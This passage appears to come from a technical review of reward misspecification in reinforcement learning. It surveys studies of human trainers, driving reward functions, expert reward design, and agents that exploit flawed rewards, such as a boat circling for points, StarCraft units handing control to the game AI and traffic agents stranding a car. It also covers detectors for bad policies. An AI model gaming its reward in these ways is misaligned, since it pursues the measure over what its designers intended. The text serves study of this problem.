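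For nonlinear systems with noise, Moldenhauer and colleagues prove recurrence, a weaker property than stability. If $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the state enters a region around the target within a fixed time with high probability, and it is likely to keep returning there for a long time. In an example they take from earlier work, a robot walking on random rough ground will eventually fall, but until then it keeps returning to the same walking postures. The guarantee also holds for nearly optimal policies, although the region may be larger. Under additional continuity conditions, it still holds when the model has small errors.

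## Studies of people who give or write rewards

Most of the faulty rewards described so far, including the lap bonus, are invented. To learn which mistakes people make in practice, researchers have watched volunteers reward an agent by pressing keys, checked the reward functions that engineers publish, and sat beside experts while they wrote a reward. In all three settings, many people judged each step or state by itself, even though the agent would add up the rewards.

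### Training an agent with two keys

In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) studied people who train an agent by watching it move and pressing one key for reward (+1) or another for punishment (−1). A program called TAMER credits each key press to the last few steps, to allow for the trainer's reaction time. It learns from these data to predict how the trainer would reward each action in each state, and the agent uses the predictions as its reward function.

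People who train agents this way usually give more reward than punishment. In an earlier experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal, 16 of 18 trainers gave more rewards than punishments during the first quarter of the session, when the agent was usually at its worst. Knox and Stone checked 46 trainers from two other experiments and found that 45 had given more reward than punishment in total, while the other had given equal amounts. Even the eight trainers whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines a game gave mostly reward.

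Generosity does no harm if the agent considers only the next reward, but it can if the agent adds rewards up. In an example from Knox's lecture, the agent gets 1 for every step towards the goal and 0 for any other step. Suppose it is one step from the goal, and the trainer gives $B$ for the final step. The agent can finish now for $B$, or step back, step forward again and then finish. The detour is better when

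$$\gamma + \gamma^2 B > B, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad B < \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma^2}$$

With $\gamma = 0.7$, the reward for the final step has to be more than 1.4 times the reward for an ordinary step, and with $\gamma = 0.9$ more than 4.7 times. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the factor is about 50, and with $\gamma = 1$ no finite reward is enough. In the experiments below, the strength of a reward depended on how fast the trainer pressed the key, and a step lasted 0.8 seconds, which is too short for anyone to press a key 50 times.

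As with the bicycle, punishing the backward step removes the loop only if the punishment is at least as large as the reward for stepping forward.

### The maze experiment

Knox and Stone recruited trainers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and asked them to "teach the robot to find the water as fast as possible". The robot was in a maze of 30 cells, and the shortest route to the water took 19 steps. Trainers could reward the robot however they chose. A session ended after the robot had reached the water five times or after 300 steps.

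Each trainer worked with an agent randomly assigned a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. The agent had a map of the maze and updated the value of every cell 40 times per step, so it almost always followed the best policy for the rewards it had learned so far. Failures therefore suggested a problem with the objective rather than slow learning.

Success fell steadily as $\gamma$ rose. Agents with $\gamma = 0$ reached the water all five times significantly more often than agents with $\gamma = 1$ (p = 0.0006) or $\gamma = 0.9$ (p = 0.03), but the difference between 0 and 0.7 could easily be due to chance. Only 42 trainers remained after exclusions, seven to ten per group, which was enough to distinguish the extremes but too few to identify the $\gamma$ at which success starts to drop.

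In every group, the trainers whose agents never reached the water had given more reward relative to punishment than any of the others. The higher $\gamma$ was, the less reward it took to make an agent fail. Some trainers evidently noticed this, since all ten with $\gamma = 0$ gave mostly reward, while most of those with $\gamma = 0.99$ or 1 gave mostly punishment. One man with $\gamma = 0.9$ reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked.

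Knox and Stone then searched the 42 learned reward functions for positive-reward loops, which they call "positive circuits", and found at least one in 35 of them, or 83%. (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* had already reported this count. A summary in the later article gives 86.6%, which doesn't match its own data.) Even among trainers who gave mostly punishment, half created a loop. With $\gamma = 1$, the best policy for any of these 35 reward functions never reaches the water.

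For most trainers this is a calculation of what would have happened without discounting, since only seven of them worked with $\gamma = 1$. A robot that walks into a wall stays where it is, so the test counts even a single wall with a predicted reward slightly above zero as a loop. An undiscounted agent would be just as sensitive to such a wall, so the 83% is a fair estimate of how often such an agent would have failed in this maze.

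### Nineteen trainers and a car on a hill

In a second analysis, Knox and Stone kept each trainer's rewards fixed and varied only the discount factor. They used recordings of 19 people who had trained an agent on mountain car, a standard problem in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top of one. They built a reward function from each recording and trained new agents on it with 15 discount factors from 0 to 1. Training lasted 4,000 runs, and each run stopped after 400 steps if the car hadn't reached the top.

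Agents got the worst possible score over the last 500 runs with all 19 reward functions when $\gamma = 1$, and with 18 of them when $\gamma = 0.99$. Yet with every reward function, the agent collected more reward per run with $\gamma = 1$ than with $\gamma = 0$. Agents with $\gamma = 1$ often drove well at first but got worse with further training, as they learned that driving in circles earned more reward. The 400-step limit kept every return finite, so the reward functions' wrong ranking of behaviors was enough to cause the failure without infinite returns.

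These 19 people had trained agents that considered only the immediate reward, and they might have pressed the keys differently for one that also considered later rewards. The maze experiment avoids this problem because each trainer worked with the discount factor being tested. But its trainers' rewards differed between groups, a problem the mountain car analysis avoids. The two results are therefore more convincing together than alone.

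They also explain why earlier systems that learned from human reward mostly used discount factors between 0 and 0.9, well below what is usual elsewhere in reinforcement learning. Nobody had remarked on this pattern before. One system used 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away kept only 13% of its value.

### Sending the agent back to the start

An agent with a low discount factor avoids the loops, but the trainer then has to teach it every step. Knox and Stone instead tried making the task continuing, so that when the robot reaches the water, it goes back to the start and keeps collecting rewards.

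This works because reaching the goal no longer ends the rewards. In the example above, an agent that walks the route repeatedly now gets 1 at every step, while one that steps back and forth gets 1 at every other step, so the route is better at any discount factor below 1. It also no longer matters whether people give generous rewards overall, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the best policy in a continuing task.

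Knox and Stone repeated the maze experiment in this form with 107 trainers. Agents with discount factors from 0 to 0.99 now did about equally well, and those with 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Generous trainers no longer did worse than strict ones. Success was lower with $\gamma = 1$, as expected in a task that never ends.

The far-sighted agents had also learned something about where the water was, not just a route to it. Knox and Stone tested the agents that had reached the water five times by blocking the last part of the route. Nine of 19 agents with $\gamma = 0.99$ found another way, compared with one of 14 with $\gamma = 0.9$, one of 12 with $\gamma = 1$ and none with a discount factor below 0.9. When the robot started from each of ten cells off the route, 18 of the 19 agents with $\gamma = 0.99$ reached the water every time. Some of their advantage may come from having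 visited different cells during training than the other agents did.

The remedy stopped working well when the agent could not keep all its values up to date. In a large problem, an agent has to concentrate on states it can reach soon. Knox and Stone imitated this in the maze with an agent that planned only from its current position, up to 40 steps ahead. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and the continuing task, this agent took 272 steps on average to reach the water for the first time, compared with 93 for the agent that updated every cell. For this agent, the continuing task was no longer detectably better than the episodic one.

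Generosity is probably the cause here too. All value estimates start at 0 and most rewards are positive, so any place the agent has visited looks better than a place it hasn't. The agent therefore stays near the start, and the trainer gets no chance to reward it for cells further along the route. Mountain car gave a similar result. Making the task continuing shortened runs by up to 153 steps, but agents with discount factors above 0.9 still did poorly.

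A final experiment added a pit closer to the start than the water. In the original maze, a trainer could succeed by punishing everything, because reaching the water was the only way to end the punishment. With a pit nearby, that strategy teaches the agent to enter the pit. The agent that updated every cell and had a continuing task again did best. But in the episodic version, the agent with weaker planning was more likely to reach the water ten times (p = 0.04). Knox and Stone suspect that this agent was worse at finding the loops, so its failure to maximise a bad objective helped the trainer.

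Knox and Stone recommend either a low discount factor or a continuing task for agents that learn from human reward, and they favour the low discount factor for present applications. Their evidence comes from one small maze and one driving problem, using a two-key keyboard interface. They acknowledge that a different interface or different instructions might change the results.

### Published rewards for self-driving cars

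In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) looked at 19 publications that apply reinforcement learning to self-driving cars and examined ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, step length and rules for ending a run. For the other nine, Knox and colleagues had to ask the researchers for the missing details.

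Their simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Presumably everyone would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten reward functions allow the comparison, and seven of those nine give the car that crashes a higher return.

One of the seven comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Its reward at each step is

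$$r = \Delta d + 0.05\,\Delta v - 0.00002\,\Delta c - 2\,\Delta s - 2\,\Delta o$$

where $\Delta d$ is the progress along the route in metres and $\Delta v$ is the change in speed in km/h. The other terms are the changes in collision damage (from 0 to 1), in the share of the car on the pavement, and in the share of the car in the opposite lane. Suppose the route is 1 km long and the car reaches 60 km/h, then swerves fully into the opposite lane after 500 metres and is a total loss. Its return is

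$$500 + 0.05\times 60 - 0.00002 - 2 \approx 501$$

The parked car scores 0, and a car that arrives safely scores 1,003. The agent loses 0.00002 points for destroying the car and regains them by driving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

A bigger penalty would help, but the car earns points for every metre, so a long enough drive outweighs any fixed penalty, much as enough laps outweigh any prize in the race. With a penalty of 600, crashing on this route scores lower than staying parked, but a crash halfway along a 2 km route still returns about 400.

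The table shows the returns for five of the reward functions.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Safe arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |
| Crossing an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |

(For the crash in the crowd, Knox and colleagues print −515.71. That figure fits a collision at zero speed, and their formula gives about −2,342 at the speed they assume. Their later results use the correct value.)

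These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and distances, but the gaps are too wide for other reasonable assumptions to close. Knox and colleagues also leave out discounting, although nearly all the researchers trained with it. Discounting wouldn't fix the CARLA reward, since nearly all the reward the car receives before the crash is positive.

In all five tasks a safe arrival has the highest return, so an agent that can drive safely should do so. These results therefore don't mean that the trained cars preferred to crash. The wrong ranking matters when an agent can't drive safely. It should then stay parked, but setting off earns a higher return.

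### Kilometres per collision

A reward function can rank arriving, parking and crashing correctly and still encourage reckless driving. In another of Knox's examples, arriving returns 10, parking returns 0 and crashing returns −50. A car that arrives 90% of the time and crashes the other 10% has an expected return of $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$. This is higher than the return for parking, although hardly anyone would accept a 10% chance of crashing.

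To measure how much risk a reward function accepts, Knox and colleagues find the probability $p$ of arriving at which driving and parking have the same expected return:

$$G_{\text{park}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}}$$

Rearranging gives the number of safe drives per crash at that point:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{park}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{park}}}$$

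For the intersection, the break-even point is $9.1/1.8$, or about 5.1 safe drives per crash. The crash adds half a drive, and each drive is about 20 metres long, so the total is roughly 0.11 km per collision. A car that crashes less often than that has a higher expected return than a parked one. For the crowd, the figure is 1.02 km. The other seven reward functions have no break-even point, because they rank even a drive that is certain to crash above parking.

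Knox and colleagues estimated how far people, including 16- and 17-year-old Americans over the legal alcohol limit, drive between collisions reported to the police. By their estimate, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers would count as acceptable under even the strictest of the nine reward functions. (One of the nine was written for a racing game, where crashes matter less.) The human figures are rough and omit unreported collisions, but these errors are unlikely to account for a factor of 2,000.

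The two reward functions that rank parking above crashing do so partly because of a time limit. At the intersection, a waiting car loses 0.01 every 0.2 seconds, and Knox and colleagues stop the count after 20 seconds. Without a limit or a discount, the parked car's return would fall below the crash's after 202 seconds, and crashing would become the better option, like the pit. The researchers who wrote this reward trained with $\gamma = 0.99$, so waiting forever lowers the return by only 1 point. The crowd task had no discount.

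With the CARLA reward and a 1 km route, a crash would need a return of about −2 million to meet even the drunk teenager's standard. One objection is that an agent that still drives badly would then learn never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that a designer can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the agent improves. They argue that the true reward shouldn't depend on how well the agent currently drives. In his lecture, Knox also warns about clipping, where software cuts large rewards down to a fixed range. If that range is −1 to 1, a collision penalty of a million is reduced to 1, the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving.

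### Hints that change the task

Many of the reward functions for driving include hints about how to drive, a practice called reward shaping, as well as rewards for results. Knox and colleagues are confident that 13 of the 19 publications use reward shaping, and consider two more arguable. The designers rewarded cars for overtaking or for keeping away from other vehicles, and penalised them for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or turning the steering wheel. Such hints are usually sensible, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

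Knox and colleagues closely examined only ten papers, including eight of the 13. None of the eight separated the hints from the true reward, used a safe method such as potential-based shaping, or discussed whether its hints were safe. Two acknowledged that they shaped the reward, and only one described any harm: its racing cars always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

Knox and colleagues found no driving agent that had learned a spectacular loop like the bicycle's. They suspect that researchers would have noticed such a loop and changed the reward before publishing. All eight research teams that described their design process had worked by trial and error, training an agent and adjusting the reward until the agent behaved well. If Knox and colleagues are right, the published rewards are the results of such tuning, and a survey of them can't show how often first attempts fail. It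 also can't show what rewards companies use in cars on the road.

### How experts write a reward

Trial-and-error reward design is also common outside driving. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners from universities and company research divisions who had designed a reward function in the past year. Twenty-two of them (92%) had refined their latest reward function by trial and error, and 15 had used reward shaping. Seven had caught an agent exploiting a loophole and changed the reward to close it.

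Booth and colleagues watched 30 other people each spend an hour designing a reward. All had studied or used reinforcement learning, and 17 were PhD students. In the task, an agent has 200 steps to eat as much as possible in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. They could train as many agents as time allowed, and the ten best designs earned a bonus of $10.

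The true reward is 1 whenever the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants shaped the reward, typically by also rewarding the agent for not being thirsty. The table shows the true reward and two that participants wrote.

| State of the agent | True reward | Participant 23 | Participant 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 | −1 |
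| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Fed but thirsty | 1 | 0.5 | −0.35 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both look reasonable as a ranking of how well off the agent is. But under participant 23's reward, an agent can get 0.5 per step by standing by the water and drinking, without ever eating. Whether eating earns more depends on how far away the food is. Suppose the agent walks to the food, turns back as soon as it becomes thirsty, and otherwise eats for as long as it can. If the food is 3 steps away, a rough calculation gives an average of about 0.6 per step, so going to eat is better. If the food is 9 steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance of arriving before its thirst returns, so the average drops to about 0.4 and staying by the water becomes the best policy.

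Booth and colleagues tested each expert's final reward by computing its best policy. With food and water in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards (83%) led to the right behaviour, though an appendix implies 24. With food and water as far apart as possible, only 14 did, so 16 experts (53%) had written a reward that failed. This is the study's most solid result because the computation doesn't depend on how well an agent learns.

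Participants' comments as they worked showed why. Most (83%) set the rewards by judging how good each state was. Participant 25, for instance, gave the best state 1 and the worst −1, and placed the others in between. Only 30% ever mentioned that the agent would add up the rewards or that it matters how often the agent visits each state. Not being thirsty is valuable because it lets the agent eat, so rewarding it confuses means with ends, as in the three-state example of Marklund and colleagues. The volunteers in the maze study had judged each step by itself in much the same way, so expertise seems to do little to prevent this mistake.

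### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

Trial and error carries another risk, which Booth and colleagues call overfitting. A designer who keeps adjusting a reward until one algorithm does well may end up with a reward that suits only that algorithm.

To see whether this can happen, they trained agents with Q-learning on 5,196 reward functions for the same task and ranked the functions by how much the agents ate during training. They then changed the discount factor $\gamma$ or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. The new rankings were almost unrelated to the old ones, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With one reward function, agents ate on about 6 of the 200 steps when $\gamma$ was 0.99 and on about 47 when it was 0.8.

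Some of this low agreement is expected, because changing the discount factor can change which policy is best. The low agreement across learning rates must come from the learning process, because the learning rate doesn't affect which policy is best. Booth and colleagues also compared four algorithms on 107 rewards that participants had tried, and agreement was again low, at most 0.25. For two of the algorithms, the best of the 107 was the plain true reward.

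It is harder to say whether the participants themselves overfitted. Booth and colleagues examined the 22 people who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked in the easier version. They retrained agents on all of these people's rewards with three standard algorithms, and counted a final choice as overfitted if another of the person's rewards did clearly better with at least one algorithm. Fifteen of the 22 final choices (68%) met this definition.

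"Clearly better" meant a difference of 20,000 steps with food over 5,000 runs, an average of 4 steps per 200-step run. If a participant had tried four rewards, the test had nine chances to find such a difference, because it compared the final reward with three others under each of three algorithms. When Booth and colleagues averaged over the three algorithms instead, the share fell to 11 of 24, or 46%. Both tests show that people passed over a better reward, but not that they had tuned the final one to their own algorithm, because neither test used the algorithm and settings that the participant had chosen.

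Participant 20 wrote an earlier reward of −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, in the order of the table, and with one algorithm the agent ate on about 28 steps per run. The participant's final choice was −5, 15, 5 and 100, and with the same algorithm the agent hardly ever ate. The final numbers divided by 100 are close to the earlier ones. Since scaling a reward leaves the best policy unchanged, the much larger numbers probably just disrupted the algorithm's learning.

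The study used one toy problem, and most of the participants were students who had an hour to work on it. Designers on a real project have months and can ask colleagues. But real tasks are much harder, and their true reward can rarely be stated in one sentence.

### Checking a reward before training

Booth and colleagues suggest that designers write two reward functions, a true reward that states the problem and a shaped reward that helps the algorithm learn. Knox gives similar advice and recommends plotting the return from each during training. If the shaped return rises while the true return falls, the shaped reward is leading the agent away from the task.

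Comparing two drives requires no training, and the same method works for other tasks. Participant 23 could have compared an agent that stays by the water with one that goes back and forth to eat. Over 200 steps, with the food 9 steps away, staying gives a return of about 100 and going back and forth gives about 77.

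## Agents trained on flawed rewards in games and simulators

Researchers can see how agents behave under flawed rewards by training them in games and simulators, where returns are finite. When an agent fails, the reward or the training may be at fault, and researchers often can't tell which from its behaviour alone.

### A boat in a lagoon

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim to be finishing quickly, ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress. The researchers used this score as the reward because they assumed a high score would mean a good race.

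The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each round to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players. According to OpenAI, completing the course normally could not have earned as high a score.

The account mentions neither a time limit nor a discount factor. But an average score exists only if runs end, so the agent was collecting a large finite return. A large enough finishing bonus could therefore have made a normal race score higher than circling for the whole run. The agent might have scored higher still by circling for most of the run and finishing just before it ended, as in the race with a time limit.

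### A ladder in Montezuma's Revenge

OpenAI suggested that human demonstrations, or even a very small amount of human feedback, might have kept the boat from circling. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used both on nine Atari games. The agents, which never received the game score, first imitated human play and then learned a reward function from choices between two clips, each 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) long. In most experiments a program made these choices according to the true score, and in others contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning made them.

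In Montezuma's Revenge, which is very hard to explore, the reward learned from the program's choices matched the true score reasonably well, but the reward learned from people's choices did not. The contractors were told to judge only the outcome visible in a clip, but they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. Ibarz and colleagues report that this created "reward pits", where the agent got stuck repeating the same fruitless behaviour. In the case that Marklund and colleagues cite, the agent stayed at the top of a ladder instead of going on to the key, so the learned reward reflected value rather than reward. The mismatch also arose because the contractors penalised death, which the game score does not, and because the game is unusually sensitive to errors in the choices.

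The return was finite here too, because each run ended at a terminal step and the algorithm applied a fixed discount factor. The algorithm also rescaled the learned reward to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over the labelled clips. If $\gamma$ were 0.99, an agent that stayed forever in a state whose reward was one standard deviation above the mean would collect a discounted return of $0.05/(1-0.99) = 5$.

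This rescaling sets the mean reward to zero by convention, because the contractors' choices can't determine what constant to add to every reward. Both clips in a pair have the same length, so adding a constant doesn't change any predicted choice. But it can change the best policy where runs can end.

Ibarz and colleagues also tested what happens when feedback stops. They froze reward functions from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. The predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. When people or the program kept comparing new clips during training, they marked such exploits as bad, so the exploits did not last.

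Ibarz and colleagues' results with human choices in Atari games support the conclusion that continuing feedback removes an exploit if the annotator recognises it as an exploit, but doesn't remove a reward pit if the annotator keeps preferring clips of the agent heading into it. This is narrower than their own conclusion that continuing feedback effectively prevents reward hacking in these games.

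### What a catalogue of cases can show

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026) contains 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people who built them. Sixteen are new first-hand reports, though the game cases mostly describe work from 2024 or earlier. The paper divides reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the usual fix is to rewrite it. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but the environment has a bug or lacks a rule, and the usual fix is to repair the environment.

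The table shows four cases in which the agent exploited what the reward measured.

| Game | What earned reward | What the agent did | Could it repeat this for more reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | Damage to enemy units or their shields | Let the shields grow back, then shot them down again | Yes |
| NetHack, played for score | Killing monsters, collecting gold, going deeper | Stayed on early levels and killed monsters | Yes |
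| Pokémon Red | Screens unlike any seen before | Stayed near animated water and flowers | Yes |
| NetHack, "Oracle" task | Standing next to the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon | Ate a mould that made nearby monsters look like other characters, sometimes the Oracle | No, success ended the task |

The StarCraft reward had the same fault as the one that led the bicycle to go in circles. It gave points for lowering a shield but took none away when the shield recovered. In the Oracle case, the agent reached a false success on the first level in about 40% of its attempts, without using a loop.

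*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) mentions more loops from earlier Atari research. In Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist, agents circled to collect the same small reward repeatedly. In Pong, an agent with a learned reward hit the ball back and forth instead of winning the point.

StarCraft is also an example of a flawed environment. In experiments that rewarded only the result of the battle, the agents' units learned to run out of the area in which the agents controlled them. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought well. The researchers changed the boundary so that this no longer happened. Dharna and colleagues would have put the case in the other category if the researchers had penalised the handover instead. In a hide-and-seek experiment, the playing area was endless, so the hiders grabbed a wall and ran away with it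 forever. The researchers fixed both the environment and the reward, by enclosing the area and penalising agents for leaving it.

In both categories, the reward ranks an unwanted policy above a wanted one in the environment as programmed, so they are the same problem in MDP terms. The distinction still helps engineers identify the easier repair.

The catalogue by Dharna and colleagues shows that these failures occur in very different systems, and it often records what fixed them. They also say that their cases show such behaviour to be commonplace, but a catalogue can't establish that, because it includes cases for being surprising and nobody counted the training runs in which nothing surprising happened. The twenty-six cases might come from a thousand runs or from many millions. The count could also be too low, since it leaves out exploits that nobody noticed.

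### Nine wrong rewards and stronger agents

Pan and colleagues studied flawed rewards through an experiment rather than relying on cases found by chance. They built nine proxy rewards across four simulated tasks, each with a stated true reward, and trained agents of different abilities on the proxies.

The proxy rewards were wrong in three ways. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights. Others measured a different quantity, such as average speed instead of travel time. One measured the right quantity over too small an area.

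| Task | Change in the proxy | Did true reward fall as models grew? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of travel time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a junction | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic policy | Too little weight on health | No |
| Pandemic policy | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
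| Riverraid (an Atari game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No |
| Riverraid | A penalty for shooting | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk instead of financial cost | Yes, gradually |

They measured an agent's ability mainly by the size of its neural network, which they varied by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also varied the training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned less true reward, and in four of those the drop was sudden.

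The traffic simulator shows how the true reward can drop suddenly. Cars from a ramp have to join a motorway, and the agent controls some of them. The true reward favours short journeys, while the proxy favours a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge with little disturbance, but larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Suppose there are 19 cars on the motorway and one on the ramp, and that all 20 drive at 18 metres per second if the car on the ramp merges. If it stops instead, the other 19 drive at 20 metres per second, and the average across all 20 cars is 19. Stopping raises the proxy reward, but the passenger in the stopped car never arrives. There is no natural halfway point between merging and stopping, so the true reward can drop all at once when a network becomes large enough to find the stopping policy.

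These runs had fixed lengths. In the collection of policies Pan and colleagues released, a traffic run lasted 270 steps and a pandemic run lasted 200. The loss from the stranded passenger was therefore finite, and the drop came from the wrong ranking.

A designer could not have identified most of these proxies as flawed by checking whether they correlated with the true reward. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs, once early in training and once for the policy with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower for the trained policy but usually still clearly positive. They found a negative correlation only for average speed in merging traffic.

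Some of the evidence is weaker than the headline claim suggests. In the traffic task, more precise actions lowered the true reward but left the proxy about the same, so the agents weren't clearly exploiting the proxy. Better testing in the pandemic task had a similar, smaller effect. The glucose result depends on whose interests count as the true reward. Larger networks gave more insulin and lowered the patient's risk, but Pan and colleagues judge them by cost, with insulin at \$0.32 a unit and an emergency visit at \$1,350. At those prices, preventing one visit is worth about 4,200 extra units of insulin. Many patients would pay more than that to avoid a visit, and for them the proxy might be the better reward.

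The count of five may also be too low. In Riverraid, a proxy reward that put too little weight on smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, so a designer who tested only larger networks would have judged it safe. But when Pan and colleagues trained the agent for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

Greater ability sometimes helped. With the shooting penalty in Riverraid, larger networks shot less but flew better and survived longer, which raised the true game score. (Some agents instead exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level.)

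Later results support the general finding, though stronger agents do not always do worse. Laidlaw and colleagues got consistent results in similar simulators, and in the Oracle task, earlier and weaker methods had never found the mould. But most of the wrong proxies Karwowski and colleagues tested caused no drop in true return. Pan and colleagues deliberately made their nine proxies wrong, so their result of five out of nine can't be used to estimate how often real rewards fail.

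Because a sudden drop in true reward gives little warning, the study also tested ways to detect bad policies without using that reward. Each detector compared an unknown policy's actions with those a trusted policy would take in the same states. A detector's score was the chance that it ranked a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a good one, so guessing would score 50%. One detector scored 89% on a traffic task but only 45% on the pandemic task. Another scored 88% on the pandemic task but 57% on a different traffic task. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, so none was reliable across tasks. Comparing actions can mislead because a policy can differ from the trusted one by being better, and a harmful change can affect only a few actions.

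### Is it the reward or the training?

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) presents a teaching program that makes it easy to calculate the difference between a wrong reward and poor training. An agent starts in one corner of a 5 by 5 grid. Reaching the goal, eight steps away in the opposite corner, gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. Entering either of two pits, the nearest four steps away, also ends the run and normally gives −10, but students can change the pit reward. All other steps give −0.1.

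With $\gamma = 0.95$, walking to the goal is worth

$$10\gamma^7 - 0.1\,(1+\gamma+\dots+\gamma^6) \approx 6.38$$

If the pit gives a reward of $R$, walking into it is worth

$$R\gamma^3 - 0.1\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2) \approx 0.857R - 0.285$$

The two are equal at $R = 7.774$. The best policy is to go to the goal when $R$ is lower and to enter the pit when $R$ is higher.

Jueng trained agents with pit rewards of 5 and 20, using ten random seeds for each. All twenty agents ended up in a pit. That was the right choice under a pit reward of 20, which made the pit worth 16.86. Under a reward of 5, the pit was worth only 4.00, so all ten agents missed a better policy. The pit is closer than the goal and ends the run, so the agents fell into it before they could learn about the goal. Jueng reports first mistaking this for reward hacking.

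The discount also affects the threshold at which the pit becomes the better option. Without discounting, reaching the goal returns 9.3 and entering the pit returns $R - 0.3$, so the pit would return more only if $R$ exceeded 9.6. The middle row of the table is a calculation, not one of Jueng's experiments.

| Pit reward | Goal and pit, discounted | Goal and pit, undiscounted | Why an agent would choose the pit |
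|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.38 and 4.00 | 9.3 and 4.7 | Poor training |
| 9 | 6.38 and 7.43 | 9.3 and 8.7 | The discount |
| 20 | 6.38 and 16.86 | 9.3 and 19.7 | The reward |

Jueng treats the reward of 5 as a case of poor exploration, not of a wrong reward. The best policy under this reward is still the intended one, but falling into the pit scores higher than wandering around without finding the goal, which a designer who set the pit at −10 is unlikely to want. With the original penalty, the same algorithm learned to reach the goal. A reward can therefore have the right best policy and still lead an agent away from it during training.

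In most real problems nobody can compute the best policy. A designer can still estimate the proxy return of the behaviour she wanted, for example from a human demonstration, and compare it with the agent's return, using the discount factor from training for both. If the agent earns more, the reward ranks the unwanted behaviour too high, whether or not training has found the best policy. If the wanted behaviour earns more, the agent hasn't found the best policy, but the reward may still be flawed because some third behaviour might earn more than either.

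In CoastRunners the agent outscored human players, which suggests that the reward was at fault. In a Minecraft case from Dharna and colleagues, the problem seems to have been the agent's training, although the reward did have a loophole. The agent learned to make an item appear in its inventory by clicking on a recipe and closing the window at the right moment. It received the reward for crafting the item but could not use the item to make anything else. Agents that crafted properly went on to better tools and much higher total rewards. Agents that started from a model trained on the first minutes of human games did not use the trick.

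### Dirt under a rug

The same question applies to Osei's cleaning robot, which hid dirt under rugs. Before training any agent, Osei compared two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, with 40 steps per run. One always covered dirt, and the other always carried it to the bin. The covering policy had an average final proxy score of 24.0 and a true score of 0, while the carrying policy scored 23.9 and 3.6. Covering usually clears the sensor's view sooner, because the robot can carry only one piece at a time. Training used $\gamma = 0.95$, which gives earlier rewards more weight, so the discount helps to break the near-tie in favour of covering.

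Osei's penalty for covering dirt or keeping it until the end was 2 points per piece. The reason for penalising these two events is an exact identity. Each piece that disappears from the sensor's view has ended up in the bin, under a rug or in the robot's hands. Over a whole run, therefore,

$$\text{proxy gain} = \text{deliveries} + \text{cost}$$

where the cost is the number of pieces covered or still in hand. If a run may have a cost of at most $K$, the deliveries can't fall more than $K$ short of the proxy gain. Osei proves this guarantee but didn't train an agent under such a limit. The guarantee is also relative, since a robot that does nothing satisfies it with no deliveries at all.

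The identity also explains why the penalty works. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost, the total reward, leaving out the shaping, becomes

$$\text{proxy gain} - \lambda\,\text{cost} = \text{deliveries} - (\lambda - 1)\,\text{cost}$$

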